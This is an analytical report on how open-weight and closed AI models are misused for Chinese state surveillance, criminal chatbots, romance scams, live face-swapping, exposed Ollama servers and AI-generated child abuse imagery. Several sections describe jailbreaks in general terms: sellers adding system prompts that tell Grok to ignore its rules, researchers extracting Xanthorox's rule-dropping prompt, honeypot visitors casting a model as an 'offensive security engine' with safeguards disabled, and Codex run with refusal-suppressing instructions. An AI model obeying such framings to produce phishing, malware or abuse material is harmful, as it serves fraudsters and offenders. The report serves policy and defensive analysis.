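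Open weights probably changed how quickly the models spread and who could afford them. Hangzhou and Weiyuan made their announcements within weeks of R1's release. Gansu is one of China's poorest provinces, and a county police force there would have had little hope of a special agreement with a leading AI company. With published weights, it needs only a contractor with suitable machines. Ryan and colleagues argue that open weights make it cheaper for Chinese companies and universities to build censorship and surveillance tools, though they do not estimate the saving. According to Remler, both iFlytek and the facial-recognition company SenseTime have used R1 to improve their products. Since iFlytek had its own model, it presumably found R1 better or cheaper for some purposes.

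Officials may have rushed to adopt DeepSeek's model partly because they wanted to be seen using it. The company's founder met Xi Jinping in February 2025, the same month as the Hangzhou and Weiyuan announcements.

The army has also sought to use these models. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents from the six months before its study in which the military sought tools based on DeepSeek, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises, cites procurement records in which the army sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen. It adds that the army has explored using these and other Chinese models on isolated internal networks. The army needs the weights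 for this because an isolated network cannot reach an outside service, but it could have got them by contract or by order even if they had not been public.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports that users who were probably in China had ChatGPT debug code for a tool to monitor social media abroad. According to their sales material, which OpenAI could not verify, the tool looked for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The code most often named Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, running through Ollama, a program for using models locally. China could not have ordered Meta to hand over the model, but Meta had already published its weights. The operators could also have managed without Llama, since code from the same account referred to Qwen and DeepSeek for another task. OpenAI could not see whether anyone deployed the tool.

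Refusal training would not stop most of this work, because ordinary users make similar requests. A shopping centre might search its footage for a red hat, and a law firm might ask for a summary of a case file. A closed provider outside China could refuse to serve Chinese police, but a Chinese provider could hardly do so. Restrictions on chips would affect the police whether or not the weights were open, and Remler writes that American export controls have limited how widely Chinese companies can run AI. But one of the army's largest DeepSeek suppliers mostly uses Huawei's chips. Ryan and colleagues want democracies to stop exporting tools designed for censorship or surveillance. They do not blame open weights as such, and recommend public funding for models that outsiders can inspect.

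### Other repressive governments

Governments without an AI industry should have the most to gain from published weights, because they have no domestic developer like DeepSeek to turn to, but few documented cases have emerged. The Human Rights Foundation reports in its newsletters that the Taliban has installed more than 90,000 Chinese-built cameras in Kabul, and that Moscow police beat a 15-year-old boy after facial recognition wrongly matched him with a suspect. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat plan a hackathon to connect 80,000 cameras and build tools to search their footage. A downloadable vision-language model would suit that purpose, but none of these accounts names a language model.

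The nearest case involves Kimsuky, a hacking group controlled by North Korea. Researchers say it is building the capacity to use privately run models to write malware and analyse data. This is espionage rather than policing, though the victims could include human-rights organisations.

When models run locally, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Poorer governments may also acquire such models by buying finished surveillance systems that contain them. China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, and buyers have little reason to ask which model a system uses. The laboratory at Minzu University says its monitoring platform is meant for countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes as well as for minority regions within China.

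### Private models for dissidents

The Human Rights Foundation, which paid for *The party's AI*, is also one of the strongest supporters of open weights. A local model gives an activist translating a witness statement more privacy, because a government may be able to demand or steal the copy a hosted provider keeps. The foundation recommends small models that run on a good personal computer, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, and a free program that reads sensitive documents aloud without sending them anywhere. For larger models, it suggests services such as Tinfoil, which says it encrypts prompts so that even its own staff cannot read them. The foundation notes that users have to trust the encryption.

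It also warns that Chinese models may repeat the party's censorship and propaganda. This is a serious drawback for a Chinese dissident, since Ryan and colleagues found that Qwen refused more often in Chinese than in English. A local model also does not protect files on a laptop that the police seize. The newsletters describe what activists could do with these tools but give no example of a local model keeping a dissident safe, though such cases would be hard to find even if they were common.

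If developers stopped publishing weights, Chinese dissidents would probably lose more than the Chinese police, because the police have other ways to get a model and dissidents usually don't. No company will install a private copy of a closed model for one activist. The police would also still have their cameras and records. In a poorer country, where neither side has another supplier, the police might lose as much as the dissidents.

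## Fraud and the market for criminal chatbots

Unlike the Chinese police, scammers can't order an AI company to install a private model. But since 2023, sellers on criminal forums and Telegram have offered chatbots that supposedly write phishing emails, scam scripts and malware without refusing. Few of these sellers built their own model. Researchers who examined the products usually found that they ran on a well-known company's model, in several cases hosted on that company's servers.

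### From WormGPT to Xanthorox

WormGPT went on sale in mid-2023. According to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, its creator reportedly built it on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, and claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware and phishing material. The research group EleutherAI had already published GPT-J's weights, so it could not have cut off WormGPT's access to the model. The journalist Brian Krebs identified the creator, who soon shut the service down and blamed the press coverage.

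Other sellers took over the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later versions that the security firm Cato Networks examined. One, advertised in February 2025, passed customers' requests to Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The seller had added a system prompt, hidden instructions that precede the user's message, telling Grok to ignore its rules. Getting a model to ignore its rules through wording alone is called jailbreaking. The other version, from October 2024, used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

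Buyers might not have noticed much difference, but Cato's Vitaly Simonovich said that xAI could in theory recognise such system prompts and revoke the seller's API keys, the codes that give a program access to a hosted model. The seller could then get new keys, which xAI would also have to find. A seller who runs Mixtral on their own machines has no need for a key that could be revoked.

KawaiiGPT appeared in July 2025 and is free. Its maker says it is a custom-built model and reports more than 500 registered users. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe it as a wrapper, software that passes requests to other companies' models, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi-K2. Google could block the requests to Gemini. Blocking requests to DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 would achieve less, because their weights are published and the maker could switch to another host.

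The developer of the chatbot Xanthorox began advertising it openly in February 2025, charged $300 a month in cryptocurrency, and said it used specially built models on dedicated servers, out of reach of the big AI companies. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote competent malicious code, but it could not search the internet or criminal forums and had no information about recent software vulnerabilities.

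Trend Micro's researchers asked Xanthorox for its system prompt and easily got it. Much of it consisted of instructions to disregard moral limits. The fine-tuning also seemed mostly to remove refusals and add a flirtatious female personality. A developer who controlled the model would hardly have needed such a jailbreak, since Hugging Face offers many free models with their refusals already removed. When the researchers asked what it ran on, Xanthorox repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. This is weak evidence, because chatbots often get that question wrong. But Trend Micro sent its findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in breach of its rules. Xanthorox may have used other companies' models as well.

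Customers who paid for privacy were therefore sending at least some of their prompts to Google. Sancho and colleagues suspect that the developer left out internet access because Google might have noticed a chatbot visiting malicious websites. If they are right, the possibility of monitoring made the product worse.

| Product | Model underneath | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | Reportedly GPT-J | No AI company |
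| WormGPT namesake, October 2024 | Mixtral | No AI company, if the seller hosts it |
| WormGPT namesake, February 2025 | Grok | xAI |
| WormGPT 4, September 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| KawaiiGPT | Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi-K2 and possibly others | Each host, for its own model |
| Xanthorox | Gemini, at least in part | Google, for Gemini |

At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho saw no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Training a competitive model costs far more than writing a good jailbreak. They also point out that malware that requests new code from a hosted model while it runs loses that ability once the provider revokes its API key. The malware could download a model instead, but a sudden download of more than 10 gigabytes to a victim's computer is likely to attract attention.

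Some sellers cheat their customers. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* describes a chatbot called DarkBERT that was probably a scam, because its seller offered it and four very similar products in a single post that disappeared after a week. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes most smaller brands as disposable labels that sellers change after a takedown or failure. It also describes the trade in stolen accounts for ordinary AI services as more important than people realise. Account thieves still depend on providers, which can close the accounts.

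### What criminals say they prefer

In 2026, the security company ReliaQuest published a review of discussions on dark-web forums, including prominent Russian-language ones. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports that criminals still circulate jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, but that their more lasting preference seems to be shifting to open-weight models stripped of their safeguards, such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These models are weaker, but they behave more predictably, can run locally, and don't depend on a provider that may end the session. Some forums have threads ranking them. One Russian-speaking user said of GPT models that "their censorship gets stronger and stronger with each update".

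The review is good evidence that some criminals have moved to open-weight models, but it quotes selected posts without counting them, so it can't reliably show how many. Forum regulars may also be more interested in AI than the average fraudster is.

Chatbots seem to be among the cheaper tools a criminal can buy. One of the WormGPT copies cost $15 or $50 a month, depending on the plan. Face-swapping software that supposedly evaded detection cost $800, and one developer charged from $1,500 to more than $8,000 to build a complete AI product. Demand for closed models also remained strong. Some AI companies give vetted security teams access to models with fewer restrictions, and a forum seller offered such accounts, first for $140 and later for up to $600. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real.

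Trend Micro's researchers, by contrast, thought criminals had little choice but to jailbreak commercial models, because local ones could not match them. Both findings may be right. Trend Micro studied products for sale, and someone who downloads a free model with its safeguards removed has no need to buy one. Criminals also don't always need their own hardware, because they can use models on servers whose owners left them unprotected. Open-weight models also improved between the two reviews.

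ReliaQuest argues that safeguards on closed models are worthwhile even though criminals can go elsewhere, because their work gets worse if refusals and bans push them to a weaker or less reliable model. This is a good argument about hacking, where the best models can do things that others can't, but it is less convincing for fraud, because a scammer mainly needs fluent messages in the victim's language. Closed models could write those years ago, and open-weight models have since reached that level.

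Most of this evidence comes from security companies, which profit when people are alarmed. Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT "a new baseline for digital risk" and invites worried readers to contact its incident response team. It shows that both tools write plausible phishing messages and simple malicious scripts. But WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had only 571 subscribers and KawaiiGPT's had 180, and Rapid7 found little evidence that KawaiiGPT does more than an ordinary chatbot. Even Sancho and colleagues, who found the claims about Xanthorox exaggerated, used their article to promote a Trend Micro product that filters chatbot traffic. These companies have tested what the tools can write and recorded their prices, but it is much harder to find out how many people lost money because a criminal had one.

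### How "Date Bait" worked

Records from an actual scam are more informative, and the fullest ones come from a group that used a closed model. In a case it named "Date Bait", OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had banned a network, very likely in Cambodia, that was using ChatGPT to defraud young men in Indonesia. Some of the users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

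To make contact, the group bought social media advertisements, with text written by ChatGPT, for a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. The advertisements targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and linked to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code and a tracking link.

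On Telegram, automated messages and workers using ChatGPT kept up the romance in increasingly explicit language. They directed the man to fake dating sites, where he saw profiles of available women and AI-written announcements congratulating other clients on their prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and urged him to complete a series of tasks, such as buying a VIP card, supporting a woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit. Each task cost more than the last, and he paid by bank transfer or digital wallet.

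The last step was a larger demand, which the workers called the "kill". One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. (That is about $1,200, although OpenAI's report gives the amount as $12,000.) Once the scammers thought they could get no more money from a man, they blocked him.

The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, help with the accounts and write daily reports that listed an estimated "kill" value for each victim. Their messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

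A local model could have done nearly all of this writing. It could have produced the advertisements, played the receptionist, drafted and translated the mentors' messages, and compiled the reports. A model stripped of its safeguards might have suited the explicit conversations better, and a local image generator could have made the logo and the pictures of women. The group would have needed suitable machines, someone to maintain them, and a model that wrote natural Indonesian. But no model could have supplied the advertising account, the Telegram accounts or the bank accounts that received the money. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason men responded.

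A local model would have hidden the group from OpenAI's investigators, but not from the companies that carried its advertisements and processed its payments. The group may have stayed with ChatGPT for convenience, and OpenAI can't tell how many similar groups had already switched to local models.

Some software for the scam industry makes it easy to switch between AI models. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), part of a joint investigation by the non-profit C4ADS and the Associated Press, examined programs used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program translated chats with victims through ChatGPT and three other services. It also included a role-playing chatbot based on GPT-4, which could help a worker with little education pose as an expert. Another program, CloudSeven, was sold to employers for monitoring staff, who in scam compounds are often victims of trafficking.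 Its code could call more than 20 models and providers, including closed models such as Claude and open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, so a customer who lost access to one could choose another. The code does not show which models anyone used, and Di Girolamo could not tell whether the part that watched employees' screens used AI.

### Borrowed faces and voices

Face-swapping is much more clearly linked to an openly released model. Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers, replaces the user's face during a live video call. A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* (May 2026) bought a copy, joined a Microsoft Teams call and watched another man move and smile with the reporter's face. *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), ChongLuaDao's translation of the investigation, gives the details.

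Haotian charged $1,998 a year for the software and $498 for each custom face, which it made from three to eight photographs. A technician installed everything remotely, and the software needed only a good gaming computer. Tom Cross of GetReal Security inspected its files and found inswapper, a face-swapping model that anyone can download from Hugging Face. Inswapper is also part of FaceFusion, a free face-swapping program.

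InsightFace, which developed inswapper, told 404 Media that the free version was for research only and that the company could not control what anonymous people did with published code. InsightFace's *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* calls the model the de facto standard for open-source face swapping. The company also says it reviews the intended use before granting a licence or access to its hosted service. Haotian needed neither, because it could build on the free copy.

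Haotian's wallets have received more than $4 million since October 2023, according to the cryptocurrency tracing firm Chainalysis. Its customers could have had similar software for free, so much of what they paid for was technical help. Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* reported in 2024 on Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that can put a face on live video using one photograph. The open model gave Haotian a cheap starting point, and its technicians made the result usable for scammers who could not install software themselves.

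The results were uneven. The face looked stretched on a man whose build differed from the reporter's. On a second man it was good enough to fool people, although the picture distorted when he spread his fingers in front of his face. In a 2025 study, a detection program that correctly classified about 89% of control samples labeled almost all of Haotian's videos as genuine.

Even here, the evidence links inswapper to a product, not to a particular theft. Other cases are vaguer. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man accused of making 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in video identity checks to obtain digital certificates that can sign legal documents. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that his face-swapping software failed for a moment and the camera recorded his real face, but it does not name the software. OpenAI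 found a user, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for simple instructions on installing FaceFusion and wanted its live face-swapping function. The user belonged to a group that seemed to be trying to recruit American officials and policy analysts, which is closer to espionage than to fraud.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) assessed 17 face-swapping tools discussed or advertised on darknet forums, Telegram and social media. Nine ran on the user's own device and eight ran online. Only five could swap faces in real time. The assessment relied on the tools' documentation and did not test whether it was accurate. The nine local tools are not necessarily all open-weight, because a program that runs locally may use a model that its developer never published.

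None of the 17 tools could clone a voice, so a fraudster who wants to do that needs separate software. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that a few seconds of audio from a social media video can be enough to imitate someone's child in a fake kidnapping call, but they do not name a model that criminals used for such calls. Voice fraud is older than the current tools. Recorded Future (2021) recounts a 2019 case in which criminals imitated the voice of a British energy company's chief executive, and $243,000 went to a bank in Hungary and then to Mexico.

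### Stopping fraud without controlling the model

The companies that scammers depend on can act against them without knowing which model wrote a message. In "Date Bait", the advertising platforms had the first opportunity to stop the scam. They had a paying customer, a list of target interests and a link to the fake service. Checking who was behind an escort advertisement before showing it to thousands of men would have worked equally well whether ChatGPT, Qwen or a person wrote the text.

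Operators of messaging services can see the next stage and much of the trade in tools. The company that sold CloudSeven ran at least 13 Telegram channels until it closed in December 2025. That month, Haotian's official channel disappeared after the magazine WIRED asked Telegram about it. Haotian kept selling without it, and 404 Media's reporter later arranged the purchase over Telegram.

Scammers also need many phone lines, because many services require a phone number to open an account. The Spanish suspect allegedly used more than 320 lines on 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities. CloudSeven's seller recommended services that rent out virtual numbers for this purpose. Phone companies could look for large numbers of lines on a few devices and check more carefully who is buying them.

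Looking for flaws in the face is a short-lived defence for identity checks. Some people ask a caller to hold up three fingers, which works only until the software improves. The World Economic Forum recommends also checking whether the video comes from a real camera. Fraudsters often use injection tools, which feed prepared or altered video to a website as if it came from the device's camera. The researchers assessed eight of these tools and judged that most could not reliably defeat modern systems that give the user unpredictable instructions and inspect the device for tampering, though they did not test the tools against every commercial system.

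Payment checks come at the end of a scam, when the victim may already believe the whole story. Rapid7 recommends that businesses divide responsibility for transfers between employees and confirm unusual requests through a separate channel. A call to the chief executive's usual number would probably have exposed the 2019 voice fraud. Victims of romance scams are harder to protect because they authorise the payments themselves, so an identity check would not stop the transfer. A bank could instead look for a series of growing payments to unfamiliar recipients, and delay the next one long enough to ask the customer what it is for.

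## Publicly reachable servers running open-weight models

A scammer who wants to use an open-weight model doesn't need a computer that can run one, because thousands of people have left their own model servers open to the internet. In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps the internet by scanning it, published *Silent Brothers*, the main attempt so far to measure AI use that no provider monitors. It counts 175,108 open servers in 130 countries. The scans recorded which models people had installed, but not the prompts they sent.

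### How a private server becomes public

All of the servers ran Ollama, a free program for using models locally. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Morgan, says in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* (2026) that about 10 million developers use it every month.

Ollama runs as a small server that takes prompts from other programs and returns the model's answers. It doesn't ask for a password, which is reasonably safe by default because it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner who wants to use the model from a second computer can change one setting to make Ollama accept requests from elsewhere, which can mean the whole internet if no firewall blocks them. Ollama still doesn't ask for a password, so anyone who finds the server can use its models, delete them or add new ones.

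Some owners may not realise that their servers are publicly reachable. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) points out that Ollama's example for Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, lets other machines connect by default, and that a common Linux firewall doesn't stop them. Other companies' products can also undo Ollama's safe default. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes NVIDIA software that exposed Ollama on Windows computers, which could have let a malicious web page plant lasting instructions in the model.

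### What 293 days of scanning found

A scanner sends a short request to many internet addresses and records which ones reply the way Ollama does. It can then query each server for its list of models and some of their settings. SentinelLABS and Censys did this for 293 days and collected 7.23 million observations.

Most of the servers were online only intermittently, and 36% appeared in the scans only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. The most attractive to a criminal looking for a free model would be the roughly 5,000 that were both capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87%.

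Just over 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code, search a database or send a message. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger could use such a server to take actions as well as generate text. But many recent models support tool calling even if the server's owner has not connected any tools, so the share of servers that could take actions for a stranger was probably well below 48%.

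Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 ranked first, second and third however the researchers counted. Owners mostly ran small, compressed models, since these fit on ordinary hardware. One flaw in a popular version could therefore affect a large share of the servers at once. A safeguard that Meta, Alibaba and Google built into their weights could also reach many of the servers, but only as owners replaced their old copies.

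### How many servers are open at once

The total of 175,108 includes every server the scanners saw at any time in 293 days, so the number open on a given day is much smaller. The total may also include some machines twice, because home internet connections often change address.

Some of the servers were probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers make look carelessly configured so they can watch what attackers do with them. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 machines running Ollama on one day in September 2025, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the machines in that network offered 49 or more services, which few real users would need. Censys removed the suspicious machines, leaving about 10,600. It then asked their models two harmless questions, including "What is your purpose?", and only about 1,500 machines answered at least one. The published account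 of the January study doesn't mention removing decoys.

Other counts vary widely. LeakIX, a company that searches the internet for unprotected systems, found 12,000 exposed Ollama instances (*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, 2026), and insecurestack found about twice as many (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*). The highest figure is an estimate by the security company Cyera, quoted in NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026). The lowest comes from a Rapid7 scan that Cornelißen describes.

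| Source | Date | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100, or about 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelOne | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 in total |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | 2026 | About 25,000 |
| Cyera, in NewMaxx | May 2026 | About 300,000 (estimate) |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

These figures don't show whether the number of servers is rising or falling, because the methods differ too much. Even the ranking of countries differs between counts. China had about 30% of the servers in the January study, the United States came first in LeakIX's count, and Germany came first in Rapid7's.

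*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a broader survey by Censys found nearly 268,000 systems running any of 44 AI products in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. But nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, so the survey is a poor measure of how many open-weight models strangers can reach.

### The 7.5% figure

The models' system prompts are the best evidence of what the owners wanted. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that the researchers could see the prompts for roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. The harms included hacking, fraud, harassment, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

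The 7.5% is a share of the quarter of models whose prompts were visible, so it amounts to a little under 2% of all the models observed. The share among the other three quarters is unknown. Their owners may have more to hide, or may use software that sends the instructions with each request. "Could enable" is also a loose standard, because a company that tests its clients' security might give a model much the same instructions as a criminal hacker would.

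The researchers also found at least 201 servers with standard "uncensored" prompts telling the model to drop its safeguards. SentinelOne calls this figure, about 0.1% of the total, a lower bound because it covers only visible prompts. The figure also leaves out models that had their safeguards removed but had no such prompt.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were using this spare capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". He may well be right, but the scan could not establish this. The researchers never saw users' requests, and an owner who sets an innocent system prompt can still ask the model for a phishing email.

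The scan also missed every model on a private machine or behind a working firewall, which is how careful people run them. It would miss a model that Chinese police run on an internal network, or one that a fraudster runs on a good gaming computer. The 175,108 servers it found therefore belong to careless owners, and there is little reason to think that serious criminals use models in the same way.

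### What strangers do with the servers

Decoy servers can record what people do with other people's servers, which a scan can't. In late October 2026, the fraud-detection company Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated Ollama and two similar programs. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked whether the server was working and which models it had. About 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate something, and about 33 addresses tried a jailbreak. In one of these attempts, the user told the model that it was an "offensive security engine" with its safety layers disabled.

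Many visitors who used a model were testing it. The most common test was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with new numbers each time so that a decoy couldn't pass with a stored answer. Others asked the model for its exact name. Someone planning to resell access would want to know whether the model is real and which one it is. The Hacker News describes Pillar Security's research into a criminal service that looked for open model servers, checked the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount.

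Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys to supply the AI for their own tools. Two were running automated programs for finding ways into computer systems. The third was running OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions meant to suppress refusals. In June, Sysdig caught an attacker using an open Ollama server in much the same way. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that took over exposed models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

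These cases prove that criminals use other people's servers, but they are too few to show how often. Rapid7's scan in November suggests that outsiders at least access many of them. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%, the list of models contained signs that an outsider had changed something. Most of these signs were markers or models loaded from unusual addresses, which let the sender confirm that the server accepts commands. On 55 servers, entries pointed to files such as password lists. Rapid7 read only the lists of models, and Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that the scan did not establish that anyone had stolen data.

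Strangers may gain access to the owners' data as well as their electricity and computing time. About 28% of the servers also had a type of model used to search documents, and Rapid7 suspects that many were connected to internal company files. A stranger might learn what is in those files by asking for a summary, and the company would lose the privacy that local deployment is meant to provide.

### Why borrowed servers hide the culprit

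Suppose a fraudster uses a model on a stranger's server to write 10,000 phishing emails. The model's developer can't see this happen. The server's owner may not notice either, since LeakIX writes that Ollama keeps no log of requests by default. If investigators managed to trace the emails to the model, they would find the owner, who had nothing to do with the fraud. When the server can also act on the internet, the attack may seem to come from an ordinary home connection, which websites tend to trust more than one from a data centre. Investigators may also be unable to find the owner. Depending on the method, SentinelOne could not tell what kind of network 16% to 19% of the servers were on.

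Using someone else's server is still riskier for a criminal than using a private computer. The owner could start keeping logs, or the server might be a decoy like those Zenity Labs and Lenhard used to gather their evidence. The models available are also usually modest. In Censys' 2025 count, about 87% of the models running took up less than 10 gigabytes. A modest model is less of a drawback for fraud than for hacking.

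Strangers can also hijack closed models. LiteLLM, one of the programs Vectoral imitated, connects a company's software to several AI providers, and Censys (2026) warns that a single break-in exposes the access keys for all of them. But a closed provider can notice unusual use of a stolen key and cancel it. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, where a stranger could use the owner's account if the owner was signed in. Ollama could also act against that abuse, but it can't stop strangers from using a model that runs on the owner's machine.

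### Closing the servers

The companies that publish the models can do little about servers that are already open. Meta declined to answer Reuters' questions about its responsibility for abuse of its models after release, and pointed to its protection tools and developer guide, which server owners can ignore. Microsoft said it assesses the risks of self-hosted, internet-exposed use before it releases a model. Ollama did not respond.

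Hosting companies are in a much better position to act. Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo hosted about a third of the servers in LeakIX's count. They can scan their own networks, warn customers and disconnect servers whose owners don't respond, without waiting for a law to require it. Censys also found that many hosting companies publish instructions for installing models like these, so they could start by making those instructions safer.

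Servers on home connections are harder to secure because only the owner can change the settings. Internet providers can at least pass on warnings. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, already sends network operators automatic reports about openly accessible services and asks them to tell the affected customers. Internet providers could also block the port that Ollama normally uses, but Censys found over 25% of the servers on a different one.

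Changing Ollama itself would help owners who never read a warning. Users have asked for a built-in password since October 2023. In September 2024 Morgan turned down working code for one and suggested that users put a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is connecting. He later explained that people's login arrangements differ and that Ollama should stick to serving models. Few people seem to follow his advice. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan of 36,769 exposed AI services in which only 2% had a login barrier of this kind. China's national vulnerability database listed the missing password as a security flaw in 2025, according to NSFOCUS's *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)*. As of November 2026, Ollama still didn't require a password.

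LeakIX calls this negligence and compares Ollama with older database programs. MongoDB once accepted connections from anywhere without a password, and in January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases and demanded ransoms. Its developers then changed the defaults. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ollama accepts only local connections until someone changes that setting. Redis, another database, is a closer precedent. Since 2016 it has refused outside connections unless the owner explicitly allows them. Ollama could similarly refuse them until the owner sets a password. This would break some existing set-ups, but it would stop both careless owners and those who copied the Docker example from exposing their servers without a password.

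A new default would protect only people who install it. About 1,000 of the servers LeakIX found were still vulnerable to a 2024 flaw that can give an attacker full control. In February 2026 Ollama fixed another serious flaw, which let strangers read other users' conversations from the server's memory. According to NewMaxx, Ollama did not label the fix a security update in the release notes, so many owners did not know they needed it.

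## Child sexual abuse imagery and laws against the tools that make it

The evidence on child sexual abuse imagery is better than that on fraud or open servers, because offenders share the images and the models that make them, and discuss which models to use. Much of this evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts may lawfully view the material to get it taken down.

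### What the analysts counted

IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to *Harm without limits* (2026). Of the 3,443 videos, 65% were in Category A, the most serious category in UK law, which includes rape and sexual torture. Among criminal videos not made with AI, 43% were in Category A.

The analysts also look for specialised models, which are general image models that someone has fine-tuned to make abuse imagery, often as a small add-on file that is easy to share and works offline. In December 2025 they found 202 of these models on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the appearance of known abuse victims, child actors or young athletes. The IWF also found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia,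 was abused between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders can download free models trained on pictures of her abuse.

The IWF reports a 26,385% rise in videos, but that percentage means little because it is calculated from a starting count of only 13. Other measures rose much less, and one fell. The table uses figures from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives a two-year total of 15,036 images and videos. The 2024 total and the numbers of still images are calculated by subtraction.

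| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 |

The number of reports more than doubled while images and videos rose by about 14%, because one report can contain a single picture or hundreds. Still images fell by about a third. Analysts told the IWF that offenders seemed to be moving from stills to video, though the IWF does not record this. The number of images rose again in 2026, when the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

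The IWF acknowledges that the video count depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports to them. If analysts gain access to one busy forum, the year's total can jump even if offenders are making no more videos than before. The share in Category A, 65%, can also rise this way if the forum's videos are unusually extreme.

The counts may also be too low. Offenders keep models and images on their own devices and exchange them through encrypted networks that the IWF cannot inspect. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that analysts can often tell that a picture is artificial only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. Analysts could easily mistake a good artificial picture of an unknown child for a photograph. AI imagery is still a small part of what the IWF finds. In 2025 it confirmed 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material of all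 kinds, of which about one in 630 included realistic AI imagery.

These figures show that offenders are making thousands of realistic AI abuse videos and sharing models specialised to depict real children, but they are not enough to determine how much AI abuse imagery exists or how fast it is growing.

### Why offenders avoid closed models

The IWF calls open-source models, its term for ones that anyone can download, "the tool of choice" for offenders. A model run locally has no moderation, and offenders can train it on their own collections. On the dark-web forums analysts watched, users warned each other not to use hosted services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, because the company might keep records and someone might trace them. Some forums banned members who tried to use these services.

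This is the clearest sign in the cases so far that monitoring changes what criminals do. Scammers and propagandists kept using ChatGPT despite OpenAI's repeated bans, but they mostly risked losing an account, whereas an offender who asks a closed service for abuse imagery risks prison.

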